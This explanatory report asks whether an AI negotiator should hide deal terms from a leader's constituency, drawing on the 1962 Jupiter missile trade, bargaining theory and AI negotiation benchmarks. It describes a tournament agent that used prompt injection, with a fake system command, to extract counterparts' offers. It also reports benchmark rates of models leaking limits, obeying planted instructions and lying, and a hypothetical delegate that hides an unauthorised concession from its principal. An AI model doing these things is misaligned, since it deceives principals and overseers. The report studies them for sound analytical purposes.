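# Should an AI Negotiator Keep the Terms of a Deal from the People Its Principal Answers To?

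## The question, the people involved and the words used

Secret diplomacy means hiding negotiations, or the promises that result, from people who would normally know about them. Governments have practised it for centuries. Secret channels have helped to end dangerous crises, but leaders have also used them to mislead the legislatures and voters who were supposed to judge the result. AI systems can now bargain on someone's behalf, and a leader who sends one to negotiate can order it to keep part of the deal from the people the leader answers to. This report asks whether the system should comply. Few writers have addressed that question, and most of the relevant work comes from diplomatic history, political theory, the law of agents and recent tests of AI systems.

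### The radar station

In a hypothetical case, the armies of State A and State B are in a standoff, and A's president sends an AI system to negotiate an end to it. The system returns with an offer from B to withdraw its forces if A closes a radar station within six months. The president accepts and orders that A's legislature and public be told only about B's withdrawal. The case roughly resembles the trade that ended the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, except that humans carried the messages then.

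The president is the principal, the person or body that gives the negotiator its instructions. The AI system is the delegate, which negotiates for the principal. B's government is the counterpart, the other side in the negotiation. A's legislature and voters are the constituency, the wider group the principal answers to. In a company, the principal might be a chief executive and the constituency the shareholders. In a union, they might be a general secretary and the members.

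An overseer is a person or body with the right to inspect and correct what the principal or the delegate does. If A's legislature has a security committee with a legal right to read the president's foreign commitments, that committee is an overseer. So is a technical auditor who is allowed to read the delegate's logs. A back channel is a line of negotiation hidden from the officials and public who would normally know of it. The delegate is using one if it talks to B over a line that A's own foreign ministry knows nothing about. A secret term is a part of the deal that does not appear in its public version, such as the promise to close the station.

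The president may want the term hidden because the deal lies outside A's win-set, the range of deals that a side's constituency would approve. If A's legislature would vote down any deal that closes the station, the president can get this one only by hiding the term. Another likely reason is to avoid an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for publicly backing down. These motives deserve different treatment, because hiding a term that the legislature would reject takes a decision away from it, while a president who is trying not to look weak may be hiding a deal that the legislature would have reluctantly passed.

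### What is secret, and from whom

Secrecy of the talks, secrecy of the terms and secrecy from the overseer are easily separated, though arguments about secret diplomacy often conflate them. A and B could hide their talks and then publish everything they agreed, including the radar station. They could also negotiate in public and put the radar promise in a private letter. The familiar argument that negotiators need privacy to try out ideas supports closing the talks, but it does not by itself justify hiding the finished terms.

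A term can be kept out of the newspapers without being kept from the overseer. Read literally, the president's order shuts out the security committee, since its members sit in the legislature. A slightly different order would let the committee read the whole agreement but require its members to keep it secret. The president could also leave a sealed record, which is a full record of the deal that is closed to the public but can be opened by named people or on a set date.

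Political theorists also distinguish shallow secrets from deep ones. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that it exists but not what it contains. A's legislature might learn that the agreement with B has a confidential annex, but not that the annex concerns a radar station. A secret is deep if outsiders do not know that it exists. The president's order creates a deep secret, because the legislature would think that B's withdrawal was the whole deal. Legislators who know of a confidential annex can demand to see it or vote against the deal because of it, but they can do neither if they do not know that it exists.

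Then there is the matter of what the delegate does to keep the secret. Withholding means not saying something, without trying to create a false belief. If a legislator asks what A gave in return and the delegate answers that it will not discuss the terms, it is withholding. Misleading means creating a false belief on purpose without stating a falsehood. The delegate could draft an announcement that B agreed to withdraw "after A held its position for eleven weeks", with every word true and the whole chosen so that readers conclude that A gave nothing. Lying means stating what one believes to be false so that others will believe it, as the delegate would if it told the legislature that A had made no promises. (Philosophers dispute whether AI systems have beliefs. A workable stand-in is what the delegate's own record of the talks contains.)

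The president's order leaves open which of these it calls for. An announcement that mentions only B's withdrawal could pass for plain withholding, but most listeners would assume they had heard the whole deal, as the president presumably hopes. The station also has to close within six months. People who live near it will notice, and a reporter will eventually ask why it is closing, so keeping the terms secret may come to require a cover story.

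### Who starts the secret

In the case so far, the principal ordered the secrecy, but a delegate could also start it. Suppose the delegate gets B's signature by promising that A will also cancel a naval exercise, and leaves this promise out of its report to the president. The president is then among the deceived, and nobody with authority chose to keep the secret. A defence of secret diplomacy that rests on the leader's judgement cannot cover this, because the leader had no chance to judge. The two situations can still look alike from outside, because in both the public version of the deal lacks a term that the delegate agreed to.

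The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, deals at length with delegates who hide things from their principals. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turned five of its duties into automatic checks on AI negotiators: loyalty, obedience to the authority the principal granted, confidentiality, candour and diligence. A delegate that promised to give up a naval exercise without asking would fail the obedience check, and one that concealed the promise from the president would fail the candour check. Every episode in Liu's benchmark has three parties (an agent, a principal and a counterparty), but the radar case has a fourth, the constituency. A delegate could meet all its duties to the president and still leave A's legislature with a false belief about what A had agreed to.

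### How far AI has entered negotiation

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models negotiate against students who were finishing an MBA negotiation course at an American business school. Each side had private instructions, a private scoring rule and up to six rounds of free-form messages. A side's surplus was the value it put on the deal minus the value of its best alternative if the talks failed, and the "pie" was the sum of the two surpluses. OpenAI's GPT-5, playing the buyer of a property, took an average of 60.3 percent of the pie across 68 deals with student sellers. The students did better in a hiring negotiation over seven issues, for which they had just had special coaching. They took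 53.8 percent across 40 deals, but their lead over GPT-5 was not statistically significant.

A good negotiator not only divides the value in a deal but also finds trades that increase the total, such as conceding on the start date in return for a higher salary. To measure this skill, Zhu and colleagues had students bargain with students, and each model with a copy of itself. The student pairs reached 87.4 percent of the maximum total value on average. Pairs of GPT-5 reached 96 percent, and pairs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80 percent. Extra software that kept track of the talks and planned each round raised Claude Opus 4.5 to about 90 percent, and with that help no model did significantly worse than the students.

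These were classroom exercises with students, not experienced diplomats, and nobody had to present the deal to a legislature. But the models date from 2025, so the results probably understate what current systems can do. Several of the models also lied often, and one had a lie rate of about 40 percent.

The other large body of evidence is a tournament that MIT researchers ran online in February 2025. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh describes the agents bargaining over a chair, a rental contract and a job. The researchers scored them on the value they created jointly, the value they claimed, the impression they left and their efficiency. Agents told to be warm generally beat agents told to be ruthless, mostly because the ruthless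 ones drove their counterparts away before reaching a deal.

The tournament entry Inject+Voss shows how an AI delegate trusted with a secret could be tricked into revealing it. It used prompt injection, which means planting text in a message so that the model receiving it treats the text as an instruction. According to MIT Sloan, the agent sent its counterparts what looked like a system command to list their offers from opening to final, with an assurance that the sender would not see the answer. The trick worked well enough to make Inject+Voss one of the tournament's best agents at claiming value. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), the researchers' paper, calls for tools to defend against such attacks.

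Liu found the same weakness in 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) as they bargained over things like refunds, medical bills and deposits. Depending on the model, they revealed the principal's limit, the worst terms the principal would accept, in 2 to 80 percent of episodes. They followed an instruction planted in the counterparty's message in 5 to 57 percent of the episodes that contained one. In another test, a simple rule-based agent earned 70 percent of the best achievable gain, but earned nothing once Liu added one sentence disclosing its limit. The counterparty in that test was a script that exploits every leak, which Liu describes as harsher than today's AI counterparties. The benchmark also did not include the leading closed models. Still, A's president could not assume that a delegate told to keep a secret would keep it.

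People may also be reluctant to let an AI negotiate for them. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites an experiment with more than 200 participants, who preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, although they got better results when the AI negotiated in their place.

Diplomats currently use AI mostly as an adviser or assistant. The Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, lists drafting speeches, analysing Security Council debates and simulating negotiations among AI's uses, and expects AI in the short term to remain "exclusively a powerful tool in the hands of diplomats". *Leading from the Edge* (2026), in The Foreign Service Journal, reports that American diplomats have built chatbots for negotiation training. In *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, Pérez-Hernández, a working diplomat, complains that colleagues paste in a draft, ask for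 a summary and close the tab. Pérez-Hernández would like agents to do far more of the preparation, but would leave political judgement and accountability with people. There is also some reason for caution about AI's advice, because when the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT, 2026) graded six leading models on conflict resolution, the best scored 47 out of 100.

On 27 November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian envoy and the head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund, told journalists at a Moscow conference that AI can draft an agreement from the data it receives and suggest further arguments for Russia's position. Life.ru, in *Дмитриев допустил использование российских нейросетей на переговорах* (2026), adds that Dmitriev wanted people to check the output and keep making the decisions. A Ukrainian outlet, РБК-Україна, in *У Путіна зізналися, що користуються ШІ для підготовки до переговорів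 з Україною*, presented this as an admission about the peace talks with Ukraine. In the remarks it quotes, Dmitriev described asking a model how to make an agreement reflect the Russian position more fully, but he did not mention Ukraine. He did not say which model.

All of this is preparation, and as of early December 2026 no state is publicly known to have let an AI system conclude the terms of an agreement. Treaty law seems to be written for human representatives. Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out when "a person" represents a state, typically by producing full powers, the document that authorises someone to act for it. That would not obviously stop a president from letting an AI delegate settle every term and then sending an official to sign. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists, because a government that had used an AI delegate in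 a back channel would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Three views of the president's order

One view is that a leader with the authority to make a deal may also decide who learns its terms, so the delegate should keep the radar promise quiet as ordered. A second view is that the people who must live with a deal are entitled to know all its terms, even if the talks were private, so the delegate should refuse to help hide the promise. A third view is that a public can agree in advance to rules for keeping some terms secret, such as a time limit and an overseer who sees everything, so the delegate may hide the promise only as those rules allow.

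## The 1962 missile trade and who was kept from knowing

The radar case is modeled on the events of October 1962. The Soviet Union had secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy responded by imposing a naval blockade and demanding their removal. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he was withdrawing them. As far as the public knew, the United States had promised only not to invade Cuba. Kennedy had also promised, through his brother Robert, to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey, a NATO ally on the Soviet border. For about 25 years, the officials who knew of this promise denied that it was part of any deal.

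President Kennedy was the principal, Attorney General Robert Kennedy was the delegate, and Khrushchev's government was the counterpart. Congress and the voters were the constituency. Turkey and the other NATO members fit these roles less neatly, since an American president does not answer to them. But NATO's council had formally approved the bases in Turkey, so its members could expect a say in closing them.

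### Two letters and a spoken message

Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October implied that a pledge not to invade Cuba would be enough. A second letter, this one public, arrived on the morning of the 27th and also demanded the removal of the Jupiters. That afternoon a missile fired from Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, and pressure grew on Kennedy to order an air strike or an invasion.

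The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, has collected the participants' accounts of what followed. After a day of argument in ExComm, the president's committee of senior advisers, a smaller group met in Kennedy's office and agreed to send a formal letter accepting the terms of 26 October, along with a spoken message from Robert Kennedy. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, proposed that the message say there could be no bargain over the missiles in Turkey, but that the president was determined to remove them and would do so once the crisis was over. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, recalled that the group agreed "without hesitation" to tell nobody outside the room. Robert Kennedy was to warn the Soviets that any mention of the assurance would cancel it.

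Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, at 7.45 that evening, and their accounts differ. In *Thirteen Days*, his memoir of the crisis, Robert Kennedy wrote that he refused any exchange made under threat and added only that the Jupiters would be gone soon after the crisis, as the president had long wanted. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, he asked about Turkey, and Robert Kennedy answered that if this was the only obstacle to a settlement, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. Robert Kennedy said that removal would take four to five months and that the president could say nothing about it publicly, because announcing it now "would seriously tear apart NATO".

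Dobrynin's version reads like a deal, with a demand, a reply and a timetable. Rusk later wrote that he had telephoned Robert Kennedy to stress that Kennedy should pass the point on only as information, not as a public pledge. Robert Kennedy replied that he was sitting with Dobrynin and had already talked to him. So Robert Kennedy may have gone further than Rusk intended when he helped frame the instructions.

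### The letter that Robert Kennedy handed back

On the day of his broadcast, Khrushchev also wrote privately to the president to confirm the arrangement on Turkey. Dobrynin delivered the letter on the 29th, and the next day Robert Kennedy asked him to take it back. Dobrynin described the meeting to Moscow in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962). Robert Kennedy confirmed that the two leaders had an "understanding" on the Turkish bases, and Dobrynin asked him a second time to be sure. But the president would not put it in a letter, however confidential. Robert Kennedy said that such a letter might surface one day and "could cause irreparable harm to my political career". He gave his word instead, and pointed to an earlier spoken promise to withdraw American troops from Thailand, which the president had kept. Dobrynin took the letter back without waiting for instructions,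 because he thought that refusing would weaken the confirmation he had just heard.

On October 27 Robert Kennedy defended secrecy as a way to protect NATO, and by the 30th he was also defending it as a way to protect himself. Both reasons may have been sincere, but only the first concerns the public. Handing back the letter also removed the closest thing to a sealed record, leaving mostly Dobrynin's cables in Moscow and Robert Kennedy's own diary. If the two governments had later disagreed about the terms, Congress would have had no agreed text to consult, and the Soviets would have had better records than the Americans.

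### Who knew

Bundy listed nine people in the room: the president, Robert Kennedy, Rusk, Bundy, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and his deputy Roswell Gilpatric, George Ball of the State Department, the Soviet specialist Llewellyn Thompson and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen. Sorensen remembered six, and Rusk named five. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin on the 27th that only two or three people in Washington knew besides him and his brother. If Bundy's list is right, he understated the number, presumably to reassure Dobrynin.

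The list does not include Vice President Lyndon Johnson, who became president 13 months later, CIA director John McCone, or UN ambassador Adlai Stevenson. Bundy believed that none of the nine told anyone else. He explained that they excluded close colleagues because the day's discussion had suggested that some of them would see even a private assurance as the betrayal of an ally.

The Soviets kept the understanding about the missile trade secret from Cuba, their ally. Garthoff (1995), in *Russian Foreign Ministry Documents On the Cuban Missile Crisis*, notes that Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy premier who went to Havana to calm Fidel Castro, did not mention it to him. Castro had found the idea of a trade repugnant.

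Even John McNaughton, the Pentagon general counsel who organised the removal of the Jupiter missiles, did not know its purpose. McNamara gave him the job and told him not to ask why, because "I'm not going to tell you". The National Security Archive (2023) reports that McNaughton later asserted in an oral history that the removal had nothing to do with the crisis, and he had no reason to think this was false. The Air Force leaders who took the missiles apart did not know either, although several guessed. Khrushchev had publicly demanded the Jupiters' removal, so anyone could suspect a trade, but the assurance was still a deep secret because outsiders had no confirmation that any private term existed.

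### What everyone else heard

Kennedy's formal letter of 27 October did not mention the private assurance. This omission withheld information, and it was also misleading. Khrushchev had that morning publicly asked for the Jupiters to be removed, so people who followed the exchange would conclude, as the White House wanted, that Kennedy had refused.

On 28 October Kennedy telephoned the three living former presidents, and his secret taping system recorded the calls. He told Dwight Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into that deal". History News Network recounts that Eisenhower then asked whether the Soviets had tried to attach any other conditions. Kennedy said the only one was that the United States would not invade Cuba, which was a lie. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), he told Harry Truman "We rejected that", meaning the demand for the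 Jupiters. This was true of the formal letter but false of the whole reply, so it is fair to call it a lie too. He told Herbert Hoover that the Soviets had gone back to "their more reasonable position". That accurately described Khrushchev's broadcast, but it was misleading because Kennedy chose it to give Hoover the wrong idea.

On 25 January 1963, the day after news broke that the Jupiters were leaving Turkey, Rusk briefed the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations in a closed session. *Briefing on Cuban Developments* (1963) is the transcript. Senator George Aiken warned that the public would connect the removal with Khrushchev's demand. Rusk replied that he had first raised the subject with Turkey's foreign minister in April 1961, that the missiles were obsolete, and that the president had rejected the message of 27 October on the day it arrived. All of this was true. He then said that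 the removal was "not the basis of any deal or agreement". Aiken asked why, if the missiles were going anyway, the government had not got something for them from Khrushchev. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper then asked whether the removal was "in no way, shape or form" connected with the Cuban settlement, directly or indirectly. Rusk, who had himself proposed the assurance, replied, "That is correct, sir."

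Rusk told this lie in a closed session, to a committee that oversaw him. He had some reason to fear a leak. The chairman had barred senators' aides from the room to prevent one, and admitted that the committee still had little control over leaks. But Rusk could have declined to discuss the matter or asked to see the chairman alone. Either would have made the senators more suspicious and left them free to act on that suspicion.

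McCone sat beside Rusk and supported his account. He told the senators that he had urged Eisenhower in 1960 to replace the Jupiters with submarine-launched Polaris missiles. If McCone didn't know about the assurance, as Bundy's list implies, he was speaking honestly. A principal who keeps a witness uninformed gets honest testimony in support of a false account, and an AI delegate that drafts briefings for officials could do the same on a larger scale.

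The administration told Turkey, Italy and NATO that it was modernising the alliance's nuclear forces. This was true but incomplete. Polaris submarines were harder to destroy than Jupiters on open launch pads, but the explanation was misleading because it hid the promise. *The Other Missiles of October* (Nash, 1997), the fullest account of the removal, quotes White House briefing papers that aimed to inform NATO's council without allowing it "an opportunity for divisive discussion or action". Council members first learned from the press that the missiles in Italy would be removed. In February they concluded that the decision was an accomplished fact and did not need their approval.

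Stevenson, who had urged Kennedy early in the crisis to consider trading missiles, fared worst. In December 1962 the *Saturday Evening Post* carried an inside account by Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, both friends of the president. In it, an unnamed official said that "Adlai wanted a Munich", a reference to the 1938 agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) recounts that the article cast him as the only adviser to dissent from the consensus, a man who "wanted to trade U.S. bases for Cuban bases". Kennedy had edited the draft, and the historian Gregg Herken found that he had pencilled in the Munich line himself. The evidence is indirect. Alsop sent the marked manuscript back to Kennedy and later wrote that it had "long since been reduced to ashes", so Herken relied on Alsop's letters and on interviews with his family.

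Kennedy used the article to mislead readers about his own missile trade by attacking Stevenson for proposing one. He also lied to Stevenson through his aide Arthur Schlesinger, claiming that he had never talked to Bartlett about the crisis.

Bundy offered a partial defence in his 1988 memoir, *Danger and Survival*. "We denied in every forum that there was any deal," he wrote, "and in the narrowest sense what we said was usually true". In that narrow sense, the message to Dobrynin only informed the Soviets of something Kennedy meant to do anyway. This is hard to reconcile with Robert Kennedy's confirmation of an "understanding", or with the threat to cancel the assurance if the Soviets mentioned it. The defence does not apply to Rusk's answer to Hickenlooper, because Rusk denied even an indirect connection.

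### Taking the missiles down

The Air Force began dismantling the Jupiters in Italy on 1 April 1963 and those in Turkey on 15 April. McNamara (1963), in *Note from Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, reported on 25 April that the last one in Turkey "came down yesterday". That was almost six months after Robert Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin, and about four weeks past the outer limit Kennedy had given him.

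The United States had to give up more to keep the promise because it was secret. Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin had not discussed Italy, but according to the National Security Archive, the United States had to remove its missiles there too to make the Turkish removal less conspicuous. It therefore removed 45 missiles after promising to remove 15. Turkey's generals did not want to give up theirs, and Washington could not tell them why it was in such a hurry. It reversed planned cuts in military aid, raising the ceiling from $120 million to $150 million, promised early delivery of fighter-bombers and sent a Polaris submarine to visit the port of Izmir. Some of this would have been necessary in an open trade too. Turkey's foreign minister told the American ambassador of a "general uneasiness" that things affecting Turkey were happening without its government's knowledge.

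The State Department also told its embassies in Ankara and Rome to avoid a "fallacious comparison" with the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba and to give photographers no official help at the launch sites. But it told them not to block pictures of missiles on the road, because doing so would create an air of mystery.

Two days after the last Jupiter missile in Turkey was taken down, a House subcommittee questioned Air Force generals about the programme. The exchange is printed in the House Committee on Appropriations' *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1964* (1963). Members asked about salvage, and Gerald Ford, a future president, asked for a missile to put in a park back home. Daniel Flood complained bitterly that nobody had told the subcommittee what was happening to the hardware, but no one in the exchange mentioned Cuba. Elsewhere in Congress a few Republicans suspected a trade, and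 Senator Barry Goldwater asked on the Senate floor, "what goes on?" Nash judges that officials easily contained such questions with "artful testimony".

### How the secret came out

The trade became public gradually. *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969, a year after Robert Kennedy's assassination, gave the first public sign that he and Dobrynin had discussed the Jupiters, though it denied any exchange. In 1970 İsmet İnönü, who had been Turkey's prime minister during the crisis, told its parliament that his government had learned in 1963 of an American deal with the Soviets, though how it learned is still unclear. Khrushchev stated outright in the second volume of his memoirs, published in 1974, that Kennedy had promised to remove the missiles in exchange. Bundy and Rusk continued to insist that there had been only an informal assurance. As records opened in Washington, historians learned more,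 and Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, was able to establish that Kennedy had privately made a "hedged promise".

At a conference in Moscow in January 1989, Dobrynin complained that *Thirteen Days* did not properly describe the trade. Sorensen then made what he called a confession: he had edited the book, and Robert Kennedy's diary "was very explicit that this was part of the deal". The trade had still been secret on the American side, he said, "so I took it upon myself to edit that out". Dobrynin's cable of 27 October became public in 1994, and his account of the returned letter a year later.

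Both Kennedys were dead by the time Sorensen made his cuts, and by his own account nobody ordered him to. He was an aide keeping his principal's secret on his own judgement. Later, people who had never been party to the secret also concealed it. Unredacted (2012), the National Security Archive's blog, found the Pentagon still blacking out references to the Jupiters in Turkey, although the Defense Department's own published histories described them.

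### What the secrecy cost

Leslie Gelb, who directed policy planning at the Pentagon in the late 1960s, argued in Foreign Policy (2012) that the belief Kennedy had won "without giving an inch" shaped American policy debates for decades. In a reprint, RealClearHistory's *JFK Didn't Really 'Stare Down' Khrushchev* (2017), he writes that the crisis set a standard of toughness "that could not be matched", because nobody had ever met it. His main example is Vietnam. He told WNYC Studios that people took the lesson that "you couldn't compromise with the North Vietnamese".

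The myth cannot have fooled McNamara, Rusk and Bundy, who all helped make Vietnam policy, because they knew about the trade. It could have misled Johnson, if nobody ever told him, or it could have influenced policy through voters and political rivals who now expected presidents to refuse bargains. Gelb mostly means the second, since he writes of the pressure on Kennedy's successors to resist compromise. But he also concedes that Americans had a "long-standing mania" against bargaining with enemies well before 1962, so it is unclear how much the secret added. The United States Institute of Peace notes that the historian Eliot Cohen has blamed Vietnam partly on the hubris of the presidents' aides after the crisis. That may be right, but that hubris would not be an effect of the secrecy, because several of those aides knew the terms.

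The secret spoiled the evidence that other people were trying to learn from. In the spring of 1963 Bundy told an audience in Boston that the crisis had "extraordinary pedagogical importance", as quoted in Commentary's *The Missiles of October*. He knew, but his listeners did not, that the account he was recommending for study left out one of the deal's terms.

Nash also says that the United States went behind the backs of smaller countries that depended on it for security and "bartered away part of that security" for its own benefit. He records the allies' gains too, including better-protected nuclear forces and more conventional weapons. Kennedy's advisers thought the allies' loss was small compared with a possible nuclear war, and Nash writes that "perhaps they are right".

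### Would an open trade have failed?

Defenders of the secrecy argue that a public trade would have split NATO or collapsed before it could end the crisis. Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of the crisis, writes of the private offer that "the gambit paid off" in *Cuban Missile Crisis Proved Compromise Is Key*. Even Gelb thought that hiding the Turkish term was key to the settlement, according to Ploughshares' *The Lost Art of Compromise*, so his complaint is about the myth that followed.

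Khrushchev had publicly proposed a trade, so an open one would probably not have failed in Moscow. The danger was opposition in Ankara, the other NATO capitals and Washington. The American ambassador in Ankara warned during the crisis that the Turks would object, and Turkish generals did resist in 1963, even though the Americans presented the missiles' removal as an upgrade. A semi-official French military review accused the United States of making a deal and sacrificing its allies' security. This evidence lends some support to Robert Kennedy's warning about NATO, although he gave it to a counterpart he was trying to persuade to keep the deal quiet.

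Nash, by contrast, finds that the removal had a negligible long-term effect on the alliance. But most allies had heard only the modernisation story, so their calm in 1963 cannot show how they would have reacted to an open concession during a crisis.

Kennedy seems to have thought a public trade would be survivable. Rusk disclosed in a letter, which Bundy read to a conference of former officials in 1987, that the president had prepared a fallback on the night of 27 October. If the private channel failed, Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official, would ask Secretary-General U Thant to propose the exchange publicly, and Kennedy could then accept it as U Thant's idea. Khrushchev's broadcast made the plan unnecessary. Rusk's account rests on his memory a quarter of a century later, and it doesn't prove that Kennedy would have gone through with the plan. Bernstein concluded that he could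 not tell from the documents he had what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had held out. Dobrynin's cables show that Khrushchev wanted the Turkish term and tried to get it in writing, but they don't prove that he needed it.

The NATO argument also largely fails to explain why Kennedy kept the trade from Congress. The congressional atomic energy committee had criticised the Jupiters two years earlier, and Hickenlooper told Rusk that he approved of removing them, so Congress would probably have accepted the removal itself. Kennedy feared the reaction to the link with Cuba, at home as well as abroad. He seems to have kept the trade secret more to avoid a political backlash than to hide a term that Congress would have refused, though senators who welcomed the removal as an upgrade might have balked at a concession made under threat.

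The case for secrecy also weakened with time. In October 1962 Kennedy had hours to avoid a war, and consulting NATO's council would have taken longer. In January 1963 a leak could still have wrecked the talks with Turkey, which partly excuses Rusk's silence but not his lie. By the end of April the missiles had been taken down. Officials could still worry about America's reputation with its allies, but the settlement no longer needed protecting. Sorensen made his cuts to the diary about six years after that.

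## The case for letting a leader restrict who knows a deal

The Kennedys' defenders say that a secret concession ended a crisis that a public one might have prolonged. Political scientists have since explained how secrecy can have this effect, and philosophers have asked whether a leader has the right to use it. Their work gives the president of State A a better defence than Rusk or Bundy offered. These writers mostly had human envoys in mind, so applying their arguments to an AI delegate means extending them.

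### Bargaining at two tables

A leader who negotiates abroad must also bargain at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) calls this a two-level game. Negotiators reach a tentative agreement (Level I), and then each side's constituents decide whether to ratify it (Level II). Putnam uses "ratify" broadly, to cover both a US Senate vote and a trade union's decision to cooperate with an austerity programme its government has negotiated. The constituents can only accept or reject the deal, because any amendment would reopen the talks with the other side.

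A side's win-set is every Level I deal that would pass at Level II. Agreement is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap. Putnam's example of a failure is the long negotiation between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands, in which several tentative agreements were rejected in one capital or the other before the two countries went to war.

Publicity can shrink a win-set. People who would lose little if the talks failed may ignore a negotiation until it becomes a public controversy, and then oppose it. Putnam thinks this happened with the Panama Canal treaty in the 1970s, and gives it as one reason most professional diplomats value secrecy. He also mentions the American attempt to trade arms for hostages with Iran, which both governments seem to have favoured and which collapsed as soon as it became public. The theory predicts which deals will survive publicity, but not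 whether a deal's collapse is a loss, since the public may oppose a deal out of panic or for good reason.

### Closing a gap of two

Some invented figures show how a secret term can make a deal possible. Suppose that B will withdraw its forces only for concessions worth 5, and that A's legislature will publicly approve concessions worth at most 3. No fully public deal would satisfy both. The president then publicly offers a troop pullback worth 3 and secretly promises to close the radar station, which is worth 2. B gets concessions worth 5, the legislature approves the pullback without knowing about the station, and both armies withdraw.

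Whether a hidden concession helps depends on who in B is asking for 5. If B's parliament insists on it, the concession is useless, because the parliament will see only 3 and vote the deal down. Secrecy makes a deal possible only if B's leaders want the 5 themselves or can quietly tell the people who do. Khrushchev didn't have to win a free vote at home, so he could accept a promise that he could not announce.

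Secrecy can also weaken A's bargaining position. Putnam, following Thomas Schelling, points out that a small win-set is an advantage because a negotiator can refuse a demand by saying "I could never get it accepted at home." American officials used this argument with Panama, warning that any treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators. Suppose B is bluffing and would settle for 3. A president who can point to the legislature's limit may get the deal for 3. If B knows the president is willing to hide terms from the legislature, B can ignore that limit, and A pays 5.

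A leader can also close the gap openly. Jimmy Carter's White House offered public works projects to win over wavering senators on the Panama treaty. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices, and the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, promised to stimulate Germany's economy. Putnam argues that the package let both leaders adopt policies they probably could not have got through alone. The terms were public, but Schmidt hid the fact that he favoured the stimulus and pretended that foreigners had pushed him into it.

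### Backing down in front of an audience

Hiding a concession may also make it easier for a leader to avoid a war. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give up first. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate. The longer the public confrontation lasts, the greater the audience cost, which is the punishment a leader would face at home for backing down. Fearon assumes that both leaders have allowed for each other's known strength and interests before the crisis begins. After that, who backs down depends on whose audience would punish a retreat more. The leader with the stronger domestic audience, usually the leader of a democracy, is less likely to back down, and by publicly raising the audience cost that leader shows the opponent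 a real willingness to fight.

*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) explains that audience costs can also commit a leader to fighting over something that was not originally worth a war. If both leaders become committed before they learn which of them is more determined, they fight.

Suppose, with invented figures, that losing the station is a loss of 2 for A's president, a war would be a loss of 9, and each week of public confrontation adds 1 to the audience cost. Giving up the station publicly is then a loss of 3 in the first week and 10 by the eighth, when the president would rather fight. If no one at home notices the concession, the loss is still only 2.

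Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, models threats between two leaders who each have a domestic audience. The model shows that a private threat, though less credible, can be just as compelling as a fully credible public one, because it leaves the threatened leader free to give in without being punished at home. Earlier models implied that leaders should threaten in public, because a leader can drop a private threat without political damage. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, summarises the motive for threatening in private as a wish not to arouse the public of the threatened state.

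In the eighth week of the example, a public ultimatum from B would fail even if the president fully believed it, because yielding would mean a loss of 10 and war a loss of 9. Suppose instead that B threatens privately and the president thinks there is only a one in four chance that B means it. Ignoring the threat has an expected loss of 2.25 and yielding a loss of 2, so the president yields. (These figures favor secrecy more than Kurizaki's result, in which the two kinds of threat can work equally well.) Kurizaki's historical illustration is the Alaska boundary dispute, over the border with Canada. The model covers only threats and leaders who quietly give in to them, though it is reasonable to extend it to a hidden clause in a signed agreement.

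Snyder and Borghard doubt that audience costs matter much in practice. They examined crises since 1945, including Suez, the Iran hostage crisis and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any such costs. Leaders mostly avoid threats that would commit them, and they leave themselves ways out, such as presenting a retreat as deference to a neutral party. Kennedy's fallback plan to have U Thant propose the missile trade was one such way out. Snyder and Borghard also argue that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than about whether a leader carries out an earlier threat.

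If they are right, this part of the defence is weaker than it looks. A president who hides a retreat from voters who would punish any inconsistency avoids a rather petty penalty and may save lives. But if the voters actually object because A needs the radar station, the president is hiding the retreat to escape their judgement of the deal itself.

### Why B would believe a secret promise

B is supposed to withdraw now in return for the closure of a station within six months. A private promise looks like what theorists call cheap talk, because the president gives up nothing by making it. Even a sincere president might be unable to keep the promise, for instance if the legislature refuses to pay for the closure. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, and secrecy doesn't prevent it.

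Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, explains why a secret promise can still be credible. When a leader who faces significant opposition at home secretly reassures an enemy, the enemy can publish the reassurance and expose the leader to punishment by that opposition. The leader has accepted an "autonomous risk", Yarhi-Milo's term for a risk now outside the leader's control, and the enemy can take this as a sign of good intentions. Yarhi-Milo tests the idea on Richard Nixon's secret assurances to China's leaders in 1972 and on the secret talks between Israeli officials and the Palestine Liberation Organization that produced the first Oslo accord in 1993. Nixon's assurances are closer to the radar case, since the Oslo talks ended in a published agreement.

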